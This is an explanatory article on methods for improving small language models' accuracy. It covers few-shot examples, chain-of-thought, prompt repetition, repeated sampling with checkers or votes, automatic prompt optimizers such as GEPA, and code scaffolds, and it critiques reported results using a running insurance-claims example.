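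Examples that show answers without any working can discourage models from writing out their reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, put five such examples before each GSM8K question, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points across 29 models. Without the examples, the models often wrote out some reasoning even though the prompt asked for only the answer. Adding the examples reduced the share of replies longer than 16 tokens from 43.7 to 4.0 percent. When the researchers cut every reply off after a few words, so that no model could reason with or without the examples, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

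Twenty finished records from the insurer's files, used as examples of this kind, would teach the model the categories and the layout, but might also teach it to fill in the 30-day field without counting. The insurer can guard against that by including the count of days in each example. Examples also don't reliably help small models more than large ones. In the grammar study, three solved pairs gave the large models their best English scores.

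### Written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model more computation and lets it use its own intermediate results, so it should help most when a task has several steps that depend on one another. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. In the direct condition, the models had to answer within a short token limit. In the other, they could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap between the models in points. A negative gap means the small model scored higher.

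| Test | 7B direct | 7B reasoning | 32B direct | 32B reasoning | Gap direct | Gap reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 23.1 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 93.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 |
| MATH (competition math) | 16.8 | 84.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 85.4 | −12.2 | 39.7 |

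Reasoning nearly closed the gap in mathematics but barely changed it on tests that mostly require recall. In mathematics, as in the grammar study, it removed about the same share of each model's errors, with reductions of 88 and 90 percent on GSM8K and 81 percent for both models on MATH.

On programming, reasoning raised the larger model's score by 23.2 points and lowered the smaller one's by 28.7. It isn't clear why, but the scoring program ran only the longest block of code in each reply, so a model that scattered fragments of code through its reasoning could lose marks for a correct solution. A user who saw only the mathematics results might apply the same prompt to code with the smaller model and lose more than a quarter of the right answers.

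The large gains in mathematics also depend on the token limit. Pushkin and colleagues gave the same Qwen 7B model GSM8K problems with no instruction and no such limit, and it scored 88.6 percent because it reasoned without being asked. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 90.9 percent. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore adds only about 2 points when this model already reasons unprompted, compared with 68 points under the token limit.

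Ariel and colleagues measured this effect in 36 models by comparing chain-of-thought with two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. For a "forced" answer, the researchers wrote the start of the reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", about a third of the replies ran long. Even with its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, scored 2.7 points higher on competition mathematics with chain-of-thought than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones.

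A simple correction connects the two figures. If w is the share of requested answers that run long, and long answers are about as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, then:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

Qwen4-Max answered at length 79 percent of the time. Multiplying the remaining 21 percent by 16.0 points gives an estimate of 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 measured. The correction worked well for mathematics but failed on a test whose answers were often long names, because a long reply on that test did not indicate reasoning.

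The choice of comparison can change which models appear to benefit more from chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found that stronger models gained less than weaker ones when the comparison was with requested answers, but more when it was with forced answers. This may explain some of the disagreement in the literature over whether chain-of-thought favors large or small models. Someone deciding how to run a model should compare chain-of-thought with the prompt they would otherwise use. The insurer has little to gain from asking its model to reason if the model already does so without being asked.

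The benefit of step-by-step prompting also depends on how hard the questions are. *QuantumBench* (2025) added a step-by-step instruction to the prompts of ten non-reasoning models answering questions about quantum science. Some of the strongest, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max, improved most, while many weaker models hardly improved. A small model can catch up on school arithmetic because it can usually perform each step and only needs space to write the steps out, but on harder material it gets the steps wrong.

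### The patent exam

*Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide stronger evidence that reasoning prompts help small models more than large ones. The researchers tested models on true-or-false statements from the exam for European patent attorneys and added one line to the prompt: "Please answer the question with justifications!" Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 45 to 57 percent and Mistral 7B's from 55 to 65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers did not change notably, and Llama 3.1 405B gained little or nothing. They conclude that asking for reasons can often close most of the performance gap.

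The evidence doesn't support that. The researchers made the comparison on a single exam question, with four statements, at several temperatures (settings for how much chance enters the choice of each token). When they tried the same line on exams from all the years, Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 48 to 50 percent. On 480 true-or-false statements, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. Guessing would also score about 50 percent, and answering "false" every time would have scored 54. Llama 3.1 405B scored 63 and OpenAI's o1 scored 82, so most of the gap remained.

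Patent experts did find Llama 3.1 8B's justifications more coherent and legally complete when the prompt included the extra line. These justifications could help an attorney who checks every answer, but they could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Models that already reason

Asking a reasoning model to reason adds little. A June 2025 report in the Wharton series, on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought, found modest average gains for models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models gained almost nothing and took noticeably longer to answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tried a stronger instruction, telling reasoning models to put in maximum effort. The models wrote 10 to 15 percent more tokens, and their accuracy was similar or slightly better.

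The same study found that these models reason less when the prompt contains a long stretch of irrelevant text or earlier conversation. Telling them to try harder lengthened the reasoning by about the same proportion as before, so it did not make up for the reduction. With a reasoning model such as Haiku 5.5, the insurer would probably gain more from removing old correspondence from the prompt than from adding "think carefully".

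Shorter reasoning can also help one model and hurt another. *RCCM* (2026) replaced a full reasoning prompt with a concise one on 60 questions. Under a limit of 2,048 tokens, the concise prompt helped a model from Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, and did so again in two repeat runs. A Qwen model gave fewer correct answers with the concise prompt every time.

### Repeating the prompt

In most language models, the computation for each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. If the insurer puts the letter before the instructions, the model processes the letter without the list of fields to look for. Sending the whole prompt twice fixes this because the second copy of the letter comes after the first copy of the instructions.

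In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the idea at Google on seven commercial models, including the inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. With reasoning off, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. The researchers used a lenient significance threshold, so chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, but those would include losses as well as gains.

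Repeating the prompt helped most on tasks where order mattered most. In one test, the model had to name the 25th entry in a list of 50 names. Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3 to 97.3 percent when the prompt included the list and question twice. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question. As a control, the researchers padded the prompt to the same length with periods, which brought no improvement.

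All seven models improved, so repeating the input helps small models but may not narrow the gap. Repetition adds little time because a model processes its input in parallel and generates only its answer one token at a time. Response times rose only with Anthropic's models on very long prompts. The insurer pays for twice as much input, but could get part of the benefit for free by putting the instructions before the letter.

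When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt improved 5 results, worsened 1 and made no significant difference to 22. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often begin by restating the question, which has much the same effect. The technique therefore suits a model such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, although the tests date from early 2025 and cover only older models.

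### Several samples with a checker

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a wrong answer once and a right one the next time. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But a user who cannot tell which answer is right and picks one at random still has only a 30 percent chance of getting a correct one. Gaining the other 53 percentage points requires a checker, such as a set of tests for a program or a database in which the insurer can look up a policy number. Best-of-n sampling uses such a checker, or a model that scores answers, to keep the best of n attempts.

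Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct sample "coverage". To estimate it, they usually draw N samples for each problem, count the C correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong samples) / (number of ways to choose k from all N)

They then average the result over all problems. Substituting C/N for p in the earlier formula would give an estimate that is too low on average.

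In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2's coverage on a set of real software bugs rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt per bug to 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt. With five attempts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6 percent, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7) or GPT-4o (24.0) fixed with one, for less than a third of the price.

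These figures assume a perfect checker, because the same tests selected the winning attempt and scored it. Real checkers make mistakes. The tests gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3 percent of the bugs. Brown and colleagues also found that 35 of 122 programming contest problems had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct.

More attempts also cannot help when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma solved 0.02 percent of the contest problems with one sample and 7.1 percent with 10,000, but no model in the older Pythia family solved any. For the same amount of computation, Llama 3 8B solved more mathematics problems at least once than Llama 3 70B did, but the 70B model was almost always better on the contest problems.

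### Several samples with a vote

In self-consistency, the user samples several answers, ignores the reasoning that led to them, and keeps the most common one. This method requires no checker and works if correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

On a question with two options, a majority of five is right when at least three of the samples are. If each is right with probability p, that happens with probability:

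10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6, this comes to 68 percent. For p = 0.4, it comes to 32 percent, so voting makes a model wrong more often on questions it usually gets wrong. Voting can also increase the gain from a better prompt. If new instructions raise p from 0.4 to 0.6, the accuracy of a single answer rises by 20 points, while the accuracy of a majority vote of five rises by 36 points, from 32 to 68 percent.

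When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote among repeated samples without a majority, as long as it is the most common. If a model gets a sum right 40 percent of the time and its errors are all different, the right answer can win nearly every large vote. But if the model makes one particular mistake 45 percent of the time, adding samples makes the vote more likely to choose that mistake.

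A single model often repeats its errors, because every sample comes from the same weights and prompt. If a model hasn't learned that burst pipes count as "escape of water", sampling it five times won't supply that fact. In *RCCM*'s repeat runs, with the temperature set to zero, only 230 of 960 replies matched the original word for word, but 882 had the same result, right or wrong.

An average score hides this problem. A model that averages 60 percent on two-option questions might have a 60 percent chance of answering each one correctly, in which case a majority vote over five samples raises the score to 68 percent. But it might instead have a 90 percent chance on half of the questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half. Voting then raises accuracy on the easy half to 99 percent but lowers it on the hard half to 16 percent, so the overall score falls to 58 percent. The insurer can check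 for this by running the model several times on each of a few dozen old claims and comparing the majority answers with the correct ones.

Voting also helps only if the model's answers vary between samples. Khera and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly judge the same four patent statements true or false. At a temperature of 0.5, it gave five different patterns of answers. At 0.3, its answers were the same every time, so a vote would have changed nothing.

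Brown and colleagues found that drawing more samples soon brings little improvement in the chosen answers. With Llama 3 8B on competition mathematics, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.4 percent at 10,000. The accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer, whether by voting or with a scoring model, rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Most of the extra coverage came from problems that the model solves perhaps once in a hundred attempts, which is too rarely for the correct answer to win a vote.

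### From more samples to better checkers

Later work on repeated sampling has focused on choosing well among the attempts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose the method according to the difficulty of each problem. On easier problems, where the first attempt is usually close, revising the answer several times can work better. Harder problems may need separate attempts that explore different approaches. Choosing the method this way matched the performance of ordinary best-of-n sampling with about a quarter of the computation.

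With extra computation, Snell and colleagues' small model could also beat one about 14 times larger on problems it already solved some of the time. Extra computation helped very little on the hardest problems. These results required training as well as prompting. The researchers found that ordinary models did not revise their answers effectively when asked, so they fine-tuned one model to revise and trained another to judge the steps of a solution.

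*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared models that differed even more in size. The 1B model surpassed the 405B model on competition mathematics, but again with the help of a separately trained model that scored the reasoning. The scoring model is a large part of the system, so the 1B figure understates the system's total size.

The full PRIME system of 2026 goes further. One component proposes each step, another checks it against the rules of the task, and a third decides whether to continue, retry or go back. The system repeats this process several times and takes a vote. Average accuracy across 86 algorithmic tasks rose from 26.8 to 93.8 percent, and accuracy on simulating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, rose from 8.9 to 92.4 percent. Xu and colleagues trained the system on worked solutions and with reinforcement learning, so these gains, unlike the N-queens result,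 are not evidence of what prompting alone can do. They credit most of the improvement to the repeated checking, which catches a wrong step before later steps build on it.

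## Prompts written by a stronger model or found by automatic search

An expensive model can study a task once and write instructions that a cheap model reuses on every request. The explanations in the grammar study worked this way. Guidance that costs F to produce and is used for N requests adds F/N to the cost of each request, plus the cost of a longer prompt. If the insurer spent $50 producing guidance for 100,000 letters, that would add 0.05 cents per letter.

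Methods differ mainly in what the stronger model is given before it writes the prompt. It may get thousands of solved examples or only a few questions without answers. A prompt optimizer gives it the small model's mistakes and has it revise the prompt repeatedly.

### Turning solved examples into rules

In *Prompt-Level Distillation*, Badhe and Shah (2026) put the stronger model's reasoning into the small model's prompt, whereas ordinary distillation changes the small model's weights. They start from examples with known answers.

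First, the strong model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives one solved example at a time. It explains why the answer is right and restates the explanation as a general rule, without names or other details. A very small model must be able to check the rule with a yes or no, such as whether a certain word is present.

Next, software groups rules with similar meanings and discards those that resemble few others. A second strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, merges each group into a single instruction.

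The small model then applies the instructions to the training examples. Gemini 3 Pro reads a sample of its mistakes and rewrites the instructions. It also sees some correct answers, so that a revision doesn't break what already works. This repeats until the error rate on separate validation examples stops improving. In use, the small model gets the full instructions with every request and answers without writing out its reasoning.

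The correction rounds matter because rules drawn from single examples can contradict one another. For instance, under one rule, a contract requiring the return of "all" information contradicts the claim that the recipient may keep some, but under another, the same wording does not mention the claim.

Badhe and Shah tested the method on three tasks. In StereoSet, the model labels a sentence as being about gender, race, profession or religion. In Contract-NLI, it classifies a contract as supporting a claim, contradicting it or not mentioning it. In LogiQA, it answers questions from logic exams. The table shows scores with a plain prompt and with the final rules. LogiQA scores are accuracy in percent, and the others are F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

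| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | Gemini 3 Flash | Gap between Gemma and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 57 → 90 | 65 → 97 | 92 → 93 | 35 → 3 |
| Contract-NLI | 67 → 83 | 71 → 78 | 77 → 86 | 10 → 3 |
| LogiQA | 67 → 70 | 56 → 56 | 80 → 84 | 13 → 14 |

On Contract-NLI, Gemma scored 83 with the rules, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 77 with a plain prompt. Badhe and Shah conclude that their method lets compact models match frontier performance. But Gemini also improved when given the rules, which it had helped write. When both models used the rules, Gemma still trailed on all three tests, and the gap on LogiQA widened slightly. Mistral's gap to Gemini on Contract-NLI grew from 6 points to 8.

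The method works best when the same questions recur. Contract-NLI has the same 17 questions for each of 607 contracts, and the software found 17 groups of rules, so the small model in effect had a marking guide for every question. LogiQA's problems have less in common, and 7,376 training examples improved Gemma's score by only 3 points. StereoSet needed only four short rules, such as assigning job titles to "profession". A person could have written those in a few minutes, so most of its 33-point gain probably came from defining the categories.

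The insurer's task resembles Contract-NLI, because the model answers the same four questions about every letter. Rules could help the model choose the type of damage, but they can't do the work of calculating the days between two dates. Badhe and Shah acknowledge that their method may not suit tasks that require calculation while the model is answering.

The method also needs a lot of data. Gemini 2 Flash, another of the cheaper models tested, scored 73 on Contract-NLI with a plain prompt, 77 with rules from 1,030 examples and 83 with rules from about 6,200. The extra examples refined the rules but added few new ones, and the prompt stayed between 4,000 and 4,700 tokens. One advantage over retraining is that a lawyer can read the rules and correct a bad one.

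### Storing guidance for later questions

Some methods store guidance in a database instead of putting all of it in one prompt. In *Big Reasoning with Small Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025) retrieve instructions when the model is about to answer. This could avoid a problem from the grammar study, where models did no better with every explanation at once than with a plain question.

*Following the Navigation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong model to write templates for finding and processing the important information in a long or complex text. The method, Navigation, has three stages: generating templates, using them to guide the small model, and updating the database. There are at most 21 templates for every 1,000 items in the dataset, so each one has to serve many questions.

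Navigation raised accuracy by an average of 10.7 percent. With it, two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, outperformed GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from 2023. The result is therefore weak evidence about how far small models are from the frontier models of late 2026.

Guidance can also be stored as changes to a model's internal state. In *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a strong model comments on uncertain steps in a small model's reasoning. The small model rewrites each step, and software records how the comment changed the small model's internal state. When the small model later reaches a similar state on a new problem, the software applies that change. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 7.97 points, to about the level of a 32-billion-parameter model. Like soft prompts, the method requires access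 to the model's internals, so it can't be used with Haiku or Luna.

### Instructions from three unanswered questions

Labeled examples are often expensive. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, May 2026) needs only three sample questions and a short phrase describing the task. A model writes a strategy for solving each question, then uses the questions and strategies to write one instruction for the whole task. This takes four calls to the model.

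One task was to pick the more sarcastic of two sentences. In a sample pair, one sentence expressed pity for a man about to lose his job, and the other for a man about to lose his yacht. The strategy for that pair dealt with exaggerated sympathy over a luxury, while the final instruction covered irony, exaggeration and satire in general. The final instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy to 76 percent, from 40 percent when the model had to devise a new strategy for each question.

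Chen and colleagues also had one model write instructions for another. The table gives accuracy in percent on 23 reasoning and language tasks for three sizes of Llama 3.1. The baseline is a short task description with a request to reason step by step.

| Model | Baseline | Instruction written by the model itself | Instruction written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 69.9 |
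| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 |

GPT-4o's instructions added 7.88 points for the 8B model, 5.33 for the 70B and 3.95 for the 405B. Chen and colleagues conclude that good prompts help smaller models more. That is true of the points gained, but the 8B model also had the most errors to correct. Its normalized gain was the lowest, at 21 percent, compared with 30 for the 70B and 26 for the 405B. The instructions narrowed the gap between the smallest and largest models from 23.0 points to 19.1, or by about a sixth.

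Using instructions written by a stronger model helped the smallest model most, which gained more than twice as much from GPT-4o's instructions as from its own. The 70B model did slightly better with its own instructions, but with only 25 questions per task, that difference could be due to chance.

Stronger models don't always write better prompts for small models. Instructions from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, raised the scores of two Mistral models by more than 8 points but lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detailed, multi-step strategies in these instructions were too complex for Flash Lite to follow.

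### How a prompt optimizer works

The methods above produce most of their guidance before measuring how the small model performs. A prompt optimizer instead tests each draft prompt and uses the results to write the next one. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best known.

GEPA begins with a simple prompt and scores it on a set of validation examples. It then runs the prompt on three training examples and records the model's reasoning, its output and any written feedback from the scoring program, such as an error message or a list of broken rules. A language model uses this record to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three examples, GEPA scores it on all the validation examples and adds it to a pool. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. Each later round starts from a prompt in the pool. When the budget runs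 out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA finds the prompts that scored highest on each validation example and picks one at random to continue from in the next round, favoring those that won on more examples. One of the insurer's prompts might be the best at reading dates and another at choosing the type of damage. A search that always continued from the prompt with the highest average could drop one of these and lose its useful instructions. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always continuing from the prompt with the highest average.

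GEPA rewrote a prompt used for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The prompt was for the second of two document searches, and the original only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version explained that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

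Across six tasks, the prompt optimizer GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. MIPROv2, an older optimizer that searches for instructions and solved examples together, added 5.6 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2.6 for Qwen3 8B. The stronger model gained more from GEPA, so the gap between the two grew from 7.8 points to 10.4.

Each task had 45 to 150 training examples and 45 to 300 validation examples. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA ran the system 1,839 to 7,051 times per task, mostly to score new prompts on the validation examples. It needed only 79 to 737 runs on training examples to find its best prompts. Optimizing GPT-4.1 Mini for all six tasks cost $86.

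### Where optimization helped and where it didn't

In October 2026, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on newer models that reason before answering. SkillOpt edits a document of written procedures and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a set of selection examples. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, and Qwen3.8-27B on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting.

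The table gives the percentage of exact matches on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and F1 scores on HotpotQA, where partly correct answers earn some credit.

| Test and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
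| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, GEPA's gains on MATH-500 were significant for both models. SkillOpt did not significantly improve either model's score on MATH-500, and it significantly lowered both models' scores on HotpotQA. GEPA made no significant difference on HotpotQA, and for Qwen it returned the original prompt.

GEPA's prompt raised DeepSeek's score on MATH-500, fixing 18 answers and breaking 4. In 12 of the 18, DeepSeek had originally hit its 4,096-token limit without giving a visible answer. In the other 6, its original answer was equivalent to the official one but formatted differently, such as "106" instead of "106°". Giummarra and colleagues found no case where the new prompt corrected faulty reasoning. A higher token limit might have recovered some of the 12 answers without a new prompt.

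GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek also included an instruction to output only the final answer, which cut the average response time from 66 to 46 seconds. Qwen also responded faster, but its prompt grew so much that total tokens per problem rose by 63 percent.

On HotpotQA, the one-line prompt left little to improve. The models already gave short answers without detailed instructions, and longer prompts tended to make the answers longer. SkillOpt's document made DeepSeek more likely to include qualifiers, and the scoring program penalized the extra words. For example, DeepSeek answered "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the official answer was "8,211".

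This seems to conflict with GEPA's original results, in which Qwen3 8B gained 20 points on HotpotQA. But in those tests the model also had to write the search queries, so a better prompt could help it find documents it would have missed. Giummarra and colleagues gave their models ten paragraphs that already included the two they needed. The insurer should therefore check what its model gets wrong before paying for an optimizer. Optimization looks promising for missing answers and wrong formats, but it may not help a model that already has the right information and uses it well.

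### Can a small model improve its own prompt?

A user without a frontier model can have the small model rewrite its own prompts. Agrawal and colleagues did this in the GEPA tests above, where Qwen3 8B gained 9.6 points from prompts it had written.

In *From Frontier to Frugal*, Akbar, Qu and colleagues at Amazon used GEPA to have two generations of Claude Haiku each revise its own prompts. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, Claude Haiku 3's score rose from 67 to 77 percent. The headline gain of 15.5 percent is this improvement relative to the starting score. Three separate runs reached 70.5, 75.75 and 78.0 percent, an average gain of 7.75 points. Haiku 3 also gained 3 points on general knowledge and 4 on school science.

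The whole optimization on MGSM used about 97,000 tokens and cost 4 cents. It expanded the prompt from 13 words to 467, adding advice to understand a problem in its original language before calculating, check the arithmetic, and watch for common mistakes.

The newer Haiku 4.5 barely improved, rising from 93.0 to 94.2 percent on MGSM and changing by 0.1 points on each of the other tests. This was partly because it had little room to improve, but its normalized gain on MGSM was also lower, at 17 percent compared with 30 percent for Haiku 3's best-known result. Akbar and colleagues suggest that the newer model had already learned the strategies GEPA was adding, and that a prompt couldn't fix its remaining mistakes.

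They also used a system called Gödel Agent to have Qwen3-4B rewrite its own program code. The model gained 2.6 points on general knowledge and 1.3 on MGSM. They had to instruct it to make changes in every cycle, to keep small models from stopping once their performance seemed satisfactory.

A small model can improve its own prompt, but a stronger model may write a better one. Akbar and colleagues didn't test this, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.3 points from its own instructions and 7.9 from GPT-4o's. The stronger model only has to write the prompt once, so using the small model instead often saves very little.

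### Overfitting to the scored examples

An optimizer keeps the best of many prompts, so part of the winner's lead is luck. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the gain that luck alone would produce:

gain from luck ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of prompts tried, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the new and old prompts' scores on each example. On MATH-500 with DeepSeek, SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 examples, and σ was 0.24. The formula gives 8.3 points, and a simulation gave a median of 6.2. SkillOpt's actual gain was 6.0 points on those examples but 0.4 on the held-out test. Some of the rules it wrote were facts about particular training problems, such as a relationship between distances in a regular octahedron.

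Using four times as many examples only halves the expected gain from luck. Even a large gain on the selection examples may not carry over to new ones. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection examples but lost 3.2 on the held-out test. Selection may have favored behavior that hurts performance on other examples.

Results also vary between runs of the same optimizer. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated the whole process with Qwen, three of the four optimized texts differed. SkillOpt lost 0.3 points on HotpotQA the first time and 3.2 the second. The insurer could run an optimizer several times and use the validation letters to choose the best text before the held-out test.

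A prompt can also overfit to the scoring program. If the program rejects "March 3" because the answer key has "03/03", an optimizer will favor prompts that make the model write dates that way.

Agrawal and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on such details by having GEPA search for prompts that lower it. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of replacing it with its answer.

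### Moving a prompt to another model

Prompts often keep much of their benefit on a different model. When Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompts added 9.0 points on average, about three-quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues found that models of different sizes tend to prefer the same prompts for question answering and for judging whether one statement follows from another, so they use a small model to choose prompts for a larger one.

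The average combines very different results across tasks. On the two mathematics tests, the transferred prompts achieved only about 28 percent of the gain from prompts made for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 87 percent on the other four tasks. A likely explanation is that the HotpotQA prompt mostly gave information about the task, such as which documents to look for, that any capable model can use. Advice about how to reason may depend more on how a particular model tends to reason.

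Prompt-Level Distillation shows a similar division. The first set of rules is written without the small model, so the same rules can serve several models. Correction rounds then use the small model's mistakes. On Contract-NLI, the rules raised Gemma's score from 67 to 81, and the corrections added 2 more points. For Mistral, the rules added 4 points and the corrections 3. Someone switching models could keep the rules and repeat only the corrections.

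*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that a working prompt often breaks when it is moved to a new model. The new model may use a different conversation format, have a different context limit or produce structured output less reliably. The paper's method separates the parts of a prompt that describe the task from those that depend on the model, and re-optimizes only the model-dependent parts.

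When the insurer replaces its small model, it can keep its labeled letters, its scoring program and its definitions of terms such as "escape of water". It should test the new model on held-out letters with both a plain prompt and the old optimized one, checking the answers' format and content. If the plain prompt does as well, the insurer can drop the optimized one. Haiku 4.5 scored 93 percent on MGSM with a plain prompt, far above any score Haiku 3 reached with an optimized prompt. If neither prompt is good enough, the insurer can run the optimizer again, starting from whichever did better.

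## Surrounding a small model with code and checks

Even with a very good prompt, the small model does the whole task itself. A scaffold moves part of the task into ordinary software, which controls what text the model receives, how often it runs and what happens to each answer.

### Dividing the work between code and the model

For the insurer, code could first find every date and possible policy number in a claim letter. It could then choose a prompt by the kind of claim, including the definition of "escape of water" only for letters about water damage. The model would pick the category and identify the dates of the damage and the customer's report. Code would subtract one date from the other, get 34 days and mark the report as late. It would then check that the category is on the insurer's list and that the policy number exists. If a check failed, it would send the record back to the model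 with an error message or pass the letter to a clerk.

The model no longer has to count days or produce a valid record unaided, but it still has to interpret the letter correctly. If it picks the wrong date, the answer will be wrong even though the subtraction is correct.

A check alone can help a lot. In a chess competition between language models, 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Flash write a legality checker for each of 145 text-based games. Flash used the game's reports of illegal moves to revise its code, over 14.5 rounds on average. During play, software tested each move Flash chose and, if it was illegal, prompted Flash again with a warning.

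The finished checkers let no illegal moves through in tests on new games. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with a checker won 56.3 percent of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2 percent. Pro played without a checker, so the result doesn't show that Flash was better at strategy.

### How one model builds a scaffold for another

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a builder model, usually the stronger one, write the scaffold, then ran a separate, weaker target model inside it.

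They used four tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Suppose a clerk puts a file in a cabinet and goes to lunch, and a colleague then moves it to a desk. Asked where the clerk will look first, a model that has read the whole story may answer "the desk" instead of "the cabinet". BigToM has 1,200 questions roughly like this, with two options each. Hi-ToM has 1,200 questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the file is, up to four levels deep. MMToM-QA has 600 about what someone at home wants or believes, based on their actions. MuMA-ToM has 900 about people who talk to one another and may be helping or hindering each other.

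The builder started with a folder containing instructions, an example of how to call the target, and 195 questions with answers, or 5 percent of the total. Its instructions were to reduce the target's "cognitive load", use few test runs and not store the answers. After reading the folder, the builder wrote a first scaffold, ran it on the 195 questions, examined the errors and revised the code. It repeated this cycle as many times as it chose, then submitted a script, which a person ran once on the full set of 3,900 questions.

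The four tests contain exactly 3,900 questions in total, so the 195 that the builder saw seem to be part of the final test. Including them would add only about 0.1 points to the final score, because the best score on those 195 was on average 2.1 points higher than the final score.

### What the scaffolds achieved

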